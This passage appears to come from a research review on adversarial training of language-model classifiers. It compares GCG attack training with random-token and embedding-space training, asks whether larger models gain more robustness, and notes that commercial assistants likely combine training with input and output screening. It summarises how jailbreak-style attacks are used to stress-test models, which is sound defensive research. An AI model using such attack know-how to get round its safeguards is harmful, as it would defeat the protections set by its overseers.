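Of the two principles, the need for a strong training attack is better supported. With the same classifiers and tasks, GCG training met a target that random-token training never reached, and it also helped against at least one other attack. But the embedding experiments show that a training attack for text can be strong enough without finding the worst possible prompt, or even producing valid text, as long as the resistance the model learns carries over to real prompts. Only tests with text attacks can establish whether it does.

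The capacity principle holds only in a weaker form for language models. Larger classifiers needed fewer examples in adversarial training and better resisted some unfamiliar attacks, but even the smallest became robust to GCG. That classifier had almost 600 times as many parameters as the smallest MNIST network, so the experiments may not have included models small enough to reveal a minimum capacity. The tasks were also simple choices between two answers, and a model that must recognise harmful requests in any form may need more capacity.

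It is uncertain how far either conclusion applies to commercial assistants. Howe and colleagues call adversarial training an industry-standard approach, but think developers probably combine it with other defences, such as separate models that screen inputs and outputs. The robustness of such a system would depend on more than the size of the main model and the attacks used to train it.
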